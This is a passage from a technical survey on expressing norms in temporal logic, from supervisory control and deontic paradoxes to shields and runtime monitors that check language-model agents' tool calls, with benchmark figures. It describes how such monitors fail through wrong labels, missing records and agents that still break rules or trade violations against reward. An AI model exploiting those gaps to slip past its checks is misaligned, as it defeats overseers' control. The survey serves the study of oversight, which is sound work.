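Schmuck and colleagues recall a 1989 theorem that corresponds to the result about perfect enforcement. A supervisor can produce exactly a given set of runs if two conditions hold. The set must be closed relative to the system, which is the relative safety condition, and no uncontrollable event can extend a prefix of a run in the set to a history that is not a prefix of any run in the set.

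Suppose the ramp is so steep that the robot cannot stop on it. The supervisor can't block the moves from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3, but it can still perfectly enforce G ¬aisle by closing the ramp at the top. If the robot can also slip from the loading bay onto the ramp, the supervisor can no longer enforce the norm, although it is still a safety property.

Supervisors also have to be non-blocking, meaning the system can always reach its goals. This is stronger than deadlock-freedom. If the robot could wait on the lower part of the ramp, a guard that blocked only the last move into the aisle would be deadlock-free and enforce G ¬aisle, but a robot on the ramp could never deliver. If delivery is one of the system's goals, a non-blocking supervisor has to keep the robot from entering the ramp at the top.

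Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), brought the same distinction into the security theory by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe. The ticks of a clock belong to the second group. A policy is then enforceable only if every violation can be traced to an action that the mechanism could have prevented. Two of their examples both involve a limit of three time units:

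- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. This is enforceable. The mechanism cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can block the next login.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. This is not enforceable, although it is a safety property. The violation occurs when the clock ticks for the fourth time, and the mechanism cannot block the tick.

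The mechanism could avoid every late delivery by refusing all requests, but it would also block requests the system would have met on time. Basin and colleagues prove that deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete for an LTL policy and a fixed finite-state description of the system.

### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Since no guard enforces F delivered perfectly, the owner may prefer a norm with a fixed deadline, such as delivery by step 10. This is a safety property, so the canonical guard enforces it perfectly. The guard allows 16 runs, because the robot can wait zero to eight steps before taking the corridor (nine runs) or zero to six steps before taking the ramp (seven runs). If the owner adds G ¬aisle, only the nine corridor runs remain.

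The deadline excludes infinitely many runs that comply with F delivered, but any guard that enforces F delivered imposes some deadline, even if its designer never chose one. Consider the histories that the guard allows and on which the robot has not yet delivered. They form a tree in which each history has only finitely many next states. If these histories could be arbitrarily long, the tree would be infinite, and by König's lemma it would contain an infinite path. The guard would then allow a run on which the robot never delivers, so it would not enforce F delivered. There must therefore be a number N such that the robot always delivers by step N.

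The same argument works for every norm in LTL+(F,U), with "has not yet delivered" replaced by "has not yet produced a good prefix". If the owner is going to use a guard, writing a deadline into the norm therefore adds no further restriction, provided the deadline is no earlier than the guard's own. It also makes the limit public, so the robot can plan for it and a monitor can detect a late delivery if the guard fails.

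If a deadline is shorter than the quickest route, no run complies, and if it is generous, the robot may put off an urgent delivery until the last permitted step. An unexpected event can also make a deadline impossible to meet when F delivered could still be satisfied. Suppose that workers close the corridor for repairs from step 7 to step 20, and the map does not show this. Under F delivered, a robot that is still in the loading bay could wait and deliver afterwards. Under the deadline combined with G ¬aisle, the guard forbids waiting at step 8, which leaves the robot with no permitted move.

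It also matters whether the deadline counts steps or seconds. Schneider compares two versions of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for too long. If the limit is a number of seconds, no mechanism that works by stopping programs can enforce it, because time goes on after the program stops. If the limit is a number of execution steps, the mechanism can stop the program before it reaches the limit. The rule then holds, but whoever was waiting still does not get the resource.

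A guard works better when the limit is counted in steps, because it can make delivery the only permitted move. In the model, every run continues forever, so a robot with one permitted move always makes it. A real robot with a flat battery makes no move, even though time keeps passing for the customer.

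## What a set of compliant runs leaves out of an obligation

A deadline makes a duty easier to enforce because a finite record can then prove that the agent has failed. The other common forms of norm also differ in whether a finite record can prove a violation.

| Form | Formula | Example | Finite proof of violation? | Finite proof of compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standing prohibition | G ¬aisle | The robot never enters the aisle. | yes, at the first step in the aisle | no |
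| obligation to maintain | G(start → (light W end)) | Once loading starts, the warning light stays on until loading ends. | yes, when the light goes off too early | no |
| obligation with a deadline in steps | G(request → (reply ∨ X reply ∨ XX reply)) | The robot replies within two steps of every request. | yes, when the deadline passes | no |
| obligation with an event as its deadline | G(surveyed → (report R ¬leave)) | The robot reports a surveyed room before it leaves. | yes, when the robot leaves | no |
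| obligation without a deadline | F delivered | The robot delivers at some point. | no | yes, at the delivery |
| recurring duty | G(request → F delivered) | A delivery follows every request. | no | no |

The norm about surveyed rooms adapts an example from *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013). Several robots search a damaged building, and each must tell the others that it has surveyed a room before it goes to another, so that they don't search the same room twice. In the formula, "surveyed" is true at the step when the robot finishes a room. From that step up to and including the step when it reports, the robot may not leave.

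The requirement to report a finished room before leaving it is a safety norm. In any trace that violates it, the robot finishes a room at some step i and leaves at some step j without reporting at any step from i to j−1. The first j+1 entries contain the whole violation, so no continuation can repair it. A robot that never leaves never has to report, so the norm in effect prohibits leaving before reporting, though it sounds like a duty to report. A guard can enforce it by keeping the robot in the room until it reports, but no guard can stop a deadline set by the clock from arriving.

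In the original formula, the condition stays true as long as the robot is in a surveyed room. Read literally, the formula requires a robot that stays in the room after reporting to send another report before it leaves. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues translate such norms into rules about the current step and the next one, using an extra proposition for "still waiting". They leave out rules that require something to happen at an unspecified later time, so their agents can follow only safety norms.

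### The objection that "shall" is not "will"

All these formulas describe what an agent does, whereas an obligation concerns what it ought to do. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that this difference may make LTL unsuitable for real norms. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent can violate an obligation without any contradiction, and the obligation still exists afterwards.
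2. An LTL formula describes a run. If the agent does what the formula excludes, the formula is simply false of that run.
3. Real laws do more than separate legal runs from illegal ones. A permission can lift a prohibition, and a violation can trigger a new duty whose fulfilment compensates for it.
4. To express such laws, LTL needs formulas for "forbidden" and "permitted". The natural choice for "p is forbidden" is G ¬p. Since a permission is the absence of a prohibition, "p is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬p, which is equivalent to F p.
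5. With these formulas, LTL gives the wrong verdict on a realistic law.

The law is a fictional privacy act modelled on Australian legislation. It forbids a company from collecting personal information without a court order. A company that does so anyway has a defence if it destroys the information before accessing it. The act also forbids the company from collecting medical information unless it is permitted to collect personal information.

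Governatori first notes that one cannot write the defence as "if G ¬personal and personal, then destroy", because no run satisfies both G ¬personal and personal. He therefore introduces an operator ⊗ for compensation. The formula p ⊗ q is true if p always holds, or if p fails at some step and q holds then or later. The act becomes four formulas:

- N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- N2: order → F personal
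- N3: G ¬personal → G ¬medical
- N4: F personal → F medical

The table compares his legal verdicts with the truth of these formulas at the start of five runs.

| Run | Legal verdict | N1 to N4 |
|---|---|---|
| court order throughout, nothing collected | compliant | N2 is false |
| no order, nothing collected | compliant | all true |
| no order, personal information collected and then destroyed unread | compliant to a lesser degree | N4 is false |
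| no order, only medical information collected | not compliant | N3 is false |
| no order, both collected together, personal information then destroyed unread | not compliant | all true |

The last run is Governatori's paradox. He put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them considered collecting the medical information illegal. The formulas do not capture this result because G ¬personal means that the company does not collect personal information, while N3 uses it to mean that the company is not allowed to. Once the company breaks the first prohibition, G ¬personal is false and N3 is trivially true, so breaking one prohibition cancels the other.

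The first and third runs fail for a related reason. N2 requires a company with a court order to use it, and N4 requires a company that collects personal information to collect medical information too. A permission would leave the agent free not to act, but F p is true only if p eventually happens.

Governatori concedes that the example defeats only "a particular formalisation" and that using F for permission makes such results likely. But he asks how else LTL could express permission, since in many laws, which prohibitions apply depends on what is permitted. He also reports that the paradox recurs in standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation. He suspects that it affects any logic that counts an act as permitted if it occurs in at least one legal state. A compensated violation results in a state that is legal to some degree, so such a logic treats the violation as permitted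 to some degree.

A set of compliant runs can cause the same confusion. If it includes runs on which the company illegally collected data and then destroyed it, the set alone does not show that the collection was illegal.

### Separate formulas for the duty and its repair

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only after another duty is violated. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, ought to ensure that an order is placed next. In LTL, these duties might be written as G full and G(¬full → X ordered).

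If we join the two formulas with "and", the second becomes redundant. Every run that satisfies G full also satisfies G(¬full → X ordered), because the cabinet is never short, so the conjunction is equivalent to G full. If the cabinet does run short, an agent that orders new medicine at once and an agent that never does both fall outside the set of compliant runs. An owner who wants to distinguish them has to check each formula separately.

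Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply to Governatori in this way. They blame his translation of "permitted" and specify the privacy act with one formula for each verdict:

- Fully compliant: G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)).
- Weakly compliant: F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical).
- Violating: F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy))).

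Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The run in the paradox satisfies the third, because the company collects medical information without an order.

The formulas also show how hard each part of the act is to police. An auditor can prove at once that a company collected medical information without an order, but can never prove that it failed to destroy personal information, because F destroy has no deadline. Alechina and colleagues remark that a real law would set a time limit, such as the next state. They also suggest replacing "destroy" with (¬read) U destroyed, since the defence requires the information to be destroyed before it is accessed. An auditor could then prove a violation as soon as the company reads the data, but still not if it keeps the data unread for ever.

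This reply refutes the claim that LTL cannot classify the runs correctly. It also answers Governatori's worry that checking a system against such formulas would be uninformative. The check would be uninformative if someone derived the formulas from the system's own runs, but here they come from the act, and a system can fail them.

It does not answer his complaint that people have to do the legal reasoning first. The act makes medical collection depend on the permission to collect personal information. The formulas mention only the court order, because whoever wrote them had already worked out that the permission depends on it. If the legislature also allowed personal collection with the customer's consent, the act's medical rule would change automatically, but someone would have to notice this and edit the formulas. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022)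 raises the same problem of human error in translation. It describes LTL as ideal for simple safety constraints and less suitable for legal or ethical norms.

### Labels for permissions and violations

The formulas can follow the act more closely if they name its legal categories. Let "may" be a new proposition for the permission to collect personal information, and let "breach" mean collecting it without permission. With ↔ for "exactly when", the act becomes:

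- G(may ↔ order)
- G(breach ↔ (personal ∧ ¬may))
- G(breach → F destroy)
- G(medical → may)

The first two formulas define the labels and forbid nothing. A company with a court order has the label "may" whether or not it collects anything, so the permission is no longer a prediction that it will collect. The medical rule refers to the permission itself, so the company cannot avoid that rule by breaking the other one. If the legislature adds consent as a second ground for permission, only the first formula changes, to G(may ↔ (order ∨ consent)).

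The duty to destroy the data depends on the label "breach" because a company with a court order may need to keep it. Governatori makes this point against the usual template for contrary-to-duty obligations, in which collecting the data would trigger the duty even if the collection was legal. The label also records information that a set of runs leaves out. G ¬breach distinguishes full compliance from compensated violation, and an auditor can count the steps labelled "breach" to tell one illegal collection from a hundred.

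Labels therefore handle permission and compensation without a new logic, but their definitions must be complete. The formula G(may ↔ order) excludes every ground for permission that its author did not list. Legal rules often work as defaults, which hold unless another rule provides an exception, and LTL has no mechanism for this. The author also decides what the labels mean, so someone could add a label "forbidden" that is true at the same step as "may".

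Statutes on AI contain duties of this kind too. Under Article 20 of the European AI Act, a provider whose high-risk system does not conform to the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites this article as an example of a contrary-to-duty obligation and notes that some such duties arise when a body "no longer" meets a requirement, so formalising them requires representing both obligation and time.

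### Deontic logics with time

A deontic logic has operators for obligation and related concepts. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines such operators with those of LTL in a system called DeoTEL. In DeoTEL, "q is obligatory" and "q is false" can both be true at the same step, and when both are, the agent is violating the obligation. A permission is explicit evidence that there is no prohibition, which is stronger than a lack of evidence for a prohibition.

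DeoTEL is tested on a set of rules for a pandemic. After a positive test, people must stay in quarantine until they test negative. If they are in quarantine when they test positive, they must also report, before the negative test, that they are in quarantine. They may not make this report while violating the quarantine. Someone who puts off the report and has left quarantine by the time of the negative test is then both obliged and forbidden to report. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL allows it if the record shows whether the person reported, because one of the two norms has then definitely been violated.

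DeoTEL carries an obligation forward from step to step until its deadline arrives or another rule cancels it, for example when a lockdown ends. It can also express a fine for leaving quarantine, due by the end of the month, and an emergency permission that overrides a default duty to stay. Soldà and colleagues avoid treating obligations as obligatory LTL formulas because those have too many consequences. An obligation to pay by January would imply an obligation to pay by every later date, so one payment would fulfil many obligations that nobody had stated.

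DeoTEL answers more of Governatori's objection than the other two replies do, because it can represent exceptions as well as permissions and violations. Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, whereas satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete. However, a fragment of DeoTEL large enough for all the examples in the paper is also PSPACE-complete, and it translates into LTL formulas of polynomial length. The translation replaces "p is obligatory" with a new proposition, much like the label "may". A computer can therefore check many norms in LTL, even if a deontic logic is better for drafting them.

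### Safety and liveness for agents that may disobey

An agent that can choose to violate a norm may do so however well someone has written it. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017), in *KONT*, conclude that nobody can ever ensure safety or liveness in the traditional sense when the parties are autonomous. They propose normative versions:

- Normative safety means that nothing bad ever happens without someone being held to account for an infraction.
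- Normative liveness means that something good is eventually done unless someone is held to account for an infraction.

For example, a hospital should not disclose patients' health information, and if it does, its administration is accountable. Doctors should always have access to patients' records, and if they don't, the network administrators are accountable for the downtime.

The word "never" is too strong, since a locked door can keep even a disobedient robot out of the aisle. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith observe in *Monitoring norms* that autonomy makes monitoring necessary when a system cannot prevent every violation. The normative definitions are useful in those cases, but whether a finite record can refute them depends on what "held to account" means. If it means that a norm names a responsible party, the record shows this as soon as the disclosure occurs. If it means that a sanction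 eventually follows, normative safety becomes G(disclosure → F sanction), which has no bad prefixes. The hospital could then postpone every sanction without any finite record proving that it broke the rule, so the sanction needs a deadline as well.

KONT compares sets of norms and does not examine runs. These norms include authorisations, which, unlike permissions, can be violated. If a hospital authorises a doctor to read a patient's record once the patient has consented, and the doctor cannot open it after the patient consents, the hospital has violated the authorisation.

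Kafalı and colleagues compared two sets of norms for surgery in a computer model with 48 possible procedures. The strict norms exclude doctors from outside the hospital, and the relaxed norms admit them in an emergency or when the hospital's server fails. The liveness score is the share of the 48 procedures that the norms support. The safety score is the share of supported procedures that the hospital's own doctors perform.

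| Norms | Situation | Liveness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | ordinary working day | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| strict | emergency | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| strict | server down | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| relaxed | ordinary working day | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| relaxed | emergency | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| relaxed | server down | 0.21 | 0.00 |

In the emergency, the relaxed norms support 35 procedures instead of five, but outside doctors perform 30 of them. The scores illustrate the trade-off more than they measure it, because the safety score treats every operation by an outside doctor as bad, even if it goes well. During the server failure, the strict norms support no operations and still get a perfect safety score, like the robot that obeys G ¬aisle by never leaving the loading bay.

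### When norms conflict

An agent may also be unable to obey all its norms. The set of compliant runs is then empty and gives the agent no basis for preferring one violation to another. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues prove in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (2015) that agents of the kind they study comply with their norms on all infinite runs exactly when no conflict arises. These agents consider only the next step, so they can reach a conflict they could have avoided.

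*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives each LTL norm a weight and lets the agent suspend norms. Each norm has an automaton that reads the run. If the agent suspends a norm for one step, the norm's automaton skips that step and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The agent then looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty, with each step counting 1% less than the one before.

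They tested this with a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that had up to four norms: keep all rooms clean (weight 1), do not get damaged (200), do not let humans be injured (40,000) and do not interrupt people who are talking (5). The robot faced four situations:

- With only the cleaning norm, it could not keep the rooms clean all the time, because a person kept making messes and its battery ran down. It cleaned for as long as it could and then recharged.
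- When a puddle threatened to damage it, the robot waited three steps for the water to evaporate. This cost 2.97, against 200 for vacuuming it up.
- When broken glass could injure a person, leaving it for even one step would have cost at least 5,001. The robot vacuumed up the glass and accepted the damage, at a cost of 200.
- When the robot could warn the person, it interrupted a phone call to do so and then left the glass on the floor for good. This cost 103.96.

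Without weights, the first dirty step would permanently violate G clean, and the robot would have no reason to clean up afterwards. The weights give it one, but the results can depend on arbitrary numbers. In the phone-call case, the penalty for leaving the room dirty for ever is 100 only because later steps count for less. If each step counted 0.5% less than the one before instead of 1%, that penalty would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass, for which the penalty is 200. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later wrongs should count for less. Their method also takes time and memory exponential in the number of norms, and the agent needs to know the probabilities of all outcomes in advance.

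Later researchers have moved towards explicit obligations. DeoTEL can represent a dilemma without contradiction, but it does not determine which norm the agent should break. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates an agent's mission from its obligations and permissions, because it is hard to design a single reward that balances them all.

### Rights that an agent can keep in reserve

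A permission to recharge is worth little to a robot that cannot reach the charger. Zhu and De Giacomo therefore define a right as a task that the agent must remain able to complete but need not carry out. They write duties and rights as LTLf formulas and look for a strategy that meets two conditions:

- It fulfils the duty whatever the environment does, within the limits that the designer has assumed.
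- At every point before it finishes, the agent could switch to another strategy that is certain to fulfil both the duty and the right.

In one example, a robot in a circular hallway has the duty to clean room A and the right to charge its battery fully. It can reach the room in either direction. One route passes the charging station and leaves enough power to return to it, but the other does not. If the robot never recharges, it fulfills its duty without exercising its right on either route, but it keeps the right only on the first.

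LTLf formulas about cleaning and charging describe only what the robot did, so they cannot express this difference. With a model of the environment, we can compute the set of states from which the robot can still guarantee both the duty and the right. Its strategy then has to fulfil the duty without leaving this set. If we label those states "available", keeping the right becomes the safety condition G available, and the first step outside the set proves that the robot has lost its right.

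Deciding whether such a strategy exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for duties alone. The computation also gives the robot what it needs to switch strategies, so it does not have to start again if it decides to recharge. Zhu and De Giacomo extend the method to duties and rights that arrive while the agent is working, with the same worst-case complexity.

A right can still make a task infeasible. By their theorem, a suitable strategy exists only if the agent could guarantee the duty and the right together from the start. If the charger might be out of order, no suitable strategy exists, even if the robot has enough power to clean the room. The designer would have to weaken the right, for example to "recharge if the charger works".

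Rights in this sense bind only the designer of the agent's strategy. If someone blocks the charger, contrary to the designer's assumptions, the robot loses its right but nobody has broken a norm. An authorisation in KONT, by contrast, would make the charger's owner accountable. Zhu and De Giacomo leave the exact connection between rights in their sense and the permissions of deontic logic for later work.

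## Temporal norms on learning agents and language-model agents

Zhu and De Giacomo's method computes the agent's strategy from its duties and rights, so a designer can prove in advance that the agent will comply. Most current agents learn their behaviour through training instead, and nobody can reliably predict what a neural network will do next by inspecting its internals. Monitors and guards still work for such agents, because whether a record is a bad prefix depends only on the norm and what the agent did.

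### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. A robot that learns to deliver this way would eventually try the ramp route, which would take it through the people-only aisle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to prevent this with a shield, a program that checks every action the learner chooses and replaces the unsafe ones.

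Suppose that the loading bay also has a wet shortcut to the corridor, on which the robot sometimes slides onto the ramp. For the norm G ¬aisle, the designer builds the shield in advance and then runs it alongside the robot:

1. Translate the norm into an automaton that accepts exactly its bad prefixes. Here two states are enough, "no violation" and "violated".
2. Write a model of the environment that lists every possible outcome of each action in each state. It can leave out whatever does not affect the norm, such as the robot's load.
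3. Combine the two into a game. The robot picks an action, the environment picks one of its outcomes, and the environment wins if the automaton reaches "violated".
4. Work backwards from the violation. A position is lost if the environment can answer every available action with an outcome that is already lost. As before, these are the aisle and both parts of the ramp.
5. In each remaining position, mark an action as unsafe if any of its outcomes is lost. In the loading bay, these are the ramp and the shortcut.
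6. At run time, keep track of the position. If the learner chooses an unsafe action, carry out a safe one instead, such as waiting or taking the corridor.

A guard, as Alechina and colleagues define it, could allow the shortcut and block only the slide. A shield, like a supervisor in control theory, cannot block the slide, so it has to block the shortcut.

The shield needs the agent's observable behaviour, the model and the norm, but no knowledge of the learning algorithm, so a designer can retrain or replace the learner and keep the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* reports that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in all its experiments, and that most of them learned better. According to the paper, a model is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, but the guarantee fails if the model omits a way of sliding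 onto the ramp.

The game also does not account for how likely each outcome is. It blocks the shortcut even if the robot slides only once in a million trips, and in a world where almost anything could go wrong, it may leave no safe action. Later shields therefore use probabilities. Designers often know these only approximately, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs shields for such cases.

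### Rewards from temporal formulas

A designer can also use the automaton to calculate rewards. The robot might earn points when it delivers and lose 100 points when the automaton reaches "violated". This requires no model of the environment, but it penalises violations instead of ruling them out. If the robot slides on 1% of its trips over the shortcut and every slide ends in the aisle, the expected penalty is one point per trip. A robot that maximises its expected reward will take the shortcut whenever it saves more than one point. The robot also has to violate the norm during training to learn the penalty.

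Trained agents often fail to comply fully with a norm even when their reward is derived from it. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) compares methods for training agents to follow LTL formulas. On one group of safety tasks, the best method succeeded 91% of the time.

*AgentLTL* applies the idea to a language model with four billion parameters. Half of the reward was a compliance score, the weighted share of the rules that a run satisfied. The rest depended on the correctness of the answer and on similarity to a reference run. On the full benchmark of 360 tasks, training raised the average compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775 and the share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. It also reduced tool calls from 50 to about nine per run. The trained model still broke rules that carried, on average, more than a fifth of the total weight.

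Rewards have an advantage over shields for rules with no bad prefix. One example is G(search → F cite), which requires a citation after every search. Because it has no bad prefix, blocking a single step cannot enforce it. *AgentLTL* postpones evaluating such rules until the run has ended, when they have a definite truth value and can count towards the reward.

### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

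A language-model agent acts by writing a request that names a tool and its arguments, for example a flight-booking service with a route and a date. Each call is a step of the run, and ordinary software can check it against the record so far before executing it. Many rules for such agents seem to suit this kind of check. *Agentproof* (2026) reports that all 15 practical agent policies in its evaluation belong to the safety fragment of LTL, though 15 is a small sample.

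#### Agent-C: does a compliant continuation exist?

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Agent-C. Its rules use predicates such as Before, After and Exists, and can refer to the arguments and results of tool calls and to data the tools store. In an online shop, for instance, the agent must identify the customer as the owner of an order before looking up the order's details. For a given order, this is (¬details) W identified. Like the clearance norm for the people-only aisle, it is a safety property that LTL+(G,X) cannot express.

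Before each tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record and uses a logic solver to check whether some finite continuation would comply with all the rules. If none exists, the call would complete a bad prefix, and the model has to generate another call. The solver treats any tool result as possible, so it can allow a call after which the agent can comply only if the tools return certain results.

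"After" rules are harder to enforce. "After opening a file, close it" is G(open → F close), which has no bad prefix. Agent-C lets the agent continue with the file open, but if the agent stops before calling close, the run ends with an error status. A rule of this form cannot include a condition on the result of the later call, so a failed attempt to close the file still satisfies it.

#### MENTOR: a shield for tool calls

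Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, adapt shielding to agents that follow a written manual. Their example is a manual for business trips, which gives rise to three rules for each route:

| Rule | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Check the distance before booking. | ¬(train ∨ flight) W checked | safety |
| Do not book a flight after a check has shown a distance under 500 km. | G(short → G ¬flight) | safety |
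| Complete a booking. | F(train_ok ∨ flight_ok) | liveness, co-safety |

The labels "train_ok" and "flight_ok" require a confirmed booking, so a failed attempt does not count. The system translates the rules into a game in which the environment chooses the tools' results. It then marks unsafe calls and calls that make progress towards an unfulfilled duty. A separate solver checks arguments such as the travel class.

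The shield also refuses the agent's request to finish while a duty remains open. This replaces the liveness norm with a safety norm, (¬done) W (train_ok ∨ flight_ok), which an agent can obey by checking distances forever. The system therefore reminds the agent of its open duties and suggests a useful next call, and a limit on the number of calls eventually ends the run.

Anand and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent passes the benchmark's compliance evaluation in all five runs. With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the shield raised the share of successful tasks from 34% to 61% for airline tasks and from 21% to 40% for retail tasks. The measure is strict, since an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs would pass all five only 59% of the time. The remaining failures still show that a run can fail even when the game is correct. Anand and colleagues describe the delay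 added by the shield as negligible.

#### ProbGuard: how likely is a violation?

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) intervenes before a violation becomes unavoidable. It records runs of the agent, reduces each situation to a few true-or-false labels, and estimates how often one combination of labels follows another. At each decision, it uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will stay within the rules, and intervenes if that probability is below a chosen threshold.

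The rules are prohibitions or duties with a deadline. One traffic rule requires a car to stop within 100 control cycles (ten seconds) of seeing a yellow light and a stop line. In LTL, the rule is G((yellow ∧ line) → (stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ … )), with up to 100 nested X operators, so it is a safety property in LTL+(G,X). A small automaton counts down the remaining steps, but as printed it accepts a response one step after the deadline. This error hardly matters when the limit is 100 cycles, but it matters more for another of the traffic rules, which has a limit of two.

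#### Measured effects

The table gives results for ordinary tasks, first without the check and then with it. Agent-C's tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with a simulated customer. ProbGuard's tests used household tasks and a threshold of 0.9.

| System and agent | Runs that break a rule | Tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, GPT-5, retail | 8% → 0% | 71% → 74% | not reported |
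| Agent-C, GPT-5, airline | 29% → 0% | 38% → 43% | not reported |
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, retail | 62% → 0% | 26% → 53% | 333 → 480 seconds per task (retail and airline) |
| ProbGuard, warns the agent | 41% → 14% | 59% → 48% | under 50 milliseconds per decision |
| ProbGuard, stops the agent | 41% → 3% | 59% → 10% | under 50 milliseconds per decision |

Agent-C appears to make agents more capable as well as more compliant, partly because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules. An unrestricted agent that books the right flight but breaks a rule gets no credit. This measure is sensible, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar one called "safe success rate". However, Kamath and colleagues' measure cannot show how many tasks the check prevented agents from completing.

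ProbGuard acts on predictions, so it can interrupt an agent that would have complied. In driving tests with a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe runs and warned up to 16 seconds before a violation. At 0.5 it raised an alarm on 75% of the safe runs, and at 0.7 on all of them. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from 30 recorded runs, although their statistical guarantee would require at least 185.

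The response to a detected problem can matter as much as the detection. *AgentLTL* tested two responses on seven models. One blocks the call with a warning but lets the agent insist, and the other ends the run after three violations of the same rule. For Kimi-K2.6, the average compliance score was 0.831 without intervention, 0.891 with warnings and 0.724 with forced endings. Ending a run prevents further forbidden steps but leaves every open duty unfulfilled. ProbGuard's completion rate in stopping mode was 10% for the same reason. For rules that combine prohibitions with duties, a designer should probably block only the offending call and tell the agent what it may do instead.

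### When the labels are wrong

All these checks operate on propositions such as "identified" or "short", and another program has to decide whether each one is true. A bad prefix therefore proves a violation only if that program labeled it correctly.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write a rule as a triggering event, a condition and a response. One rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything that should not get wet. In LTL it is G(pour → wettable), a safety property that a single step can violate. The formula is simple, and the hard part is deciding what counts as "wettable", which the system looks up in a list of objects. With handwritten rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%.

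The results were worse when OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the rules and the code for their conditions. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the household robot, which would mean that almost all the alarms were justified but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. They also describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is inconsistent with that recall. One condition failed to check whether the robot was holding a lit candle. Another did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. A vaguely worded instruction about pouring led to a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

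Two reasonable ways of assigning a label can also disagree. *AgentLTL* labels an answer "grounded" if every name, file path and number in it appeared in some tool's output. In one experiment, 20.9% of answers met this test. A language model that judged whether the tool outputs supported every factual claim accepted only 6.4%. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but because both methods rejected most answers, they would agree on about 75% by chance. Part of the gap comes from refusals, which contain no names or numbers and so count as grounded under the first method.

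Labelling errors accumulate over a run because later steps cannot undo a good or bad prefix. Suppose a labeller wrongly reports a forbidden event at 1% of steps, independently each time. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one false report is about 39%, and one is enough for a monitor of G ¬p to declare a permanent violation. For a norm like (¬details) W identified, a single false "identified" completes a false good prefix, so the monitor declares the norm permanently satisfied and can stop checking. A designer who cannot make labels reliable should use a second source to confirm any label that completes a good or bad prefix before acting on the verdict.

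The best protection is to take labels from records that the agent does not write. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), application code checks whether an approval is valid, and the language model supplies none of the propositions that the safety verdict depends on. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) also uses recorded tool calls and direct readings of the environment. A call can succeed without having its expected effect, so *Soteria* (2026) also describes a check after execution. If the agent cancels a reservation and the result does not show it as cancelled, the system halts, because its description of the tool must be wrong.

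Some labels must come from free text, such as whether a traveller has given an urgent reason for a business-class ticket. Anand and colleagues use a separate language model for this and limit it to a few permitted labels for each tool result. Open-weight models did this poorly without fine-tuning, while the small commercial model GPT-4.1 mini was good enough. After fine-tuning on labels from one domain, a model with four billion parameters performed about as well in others.

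A record may also lack the information needed to check a rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to two existing collections of agent runs and found that approvals, timestamps and changes of state were mostly missing. When approvals are not recorded, a rule like "no payment before approval" reduces to "no payment", and keyword matching would have given the same verdicts.

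### Translating rules from English

Someone also has to translate the written rule into a formula, and estimates of how well language models do this vary widely. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) found nearly perfect scores on older benchmarks, but they argue that those benchmarks test only the logical structure and that systems struggle to connect the propositions to a particular environment. On a harder test in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of a specialised system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended ones. The general models in that comparison scored 15% or less, though they were already old by 2026.

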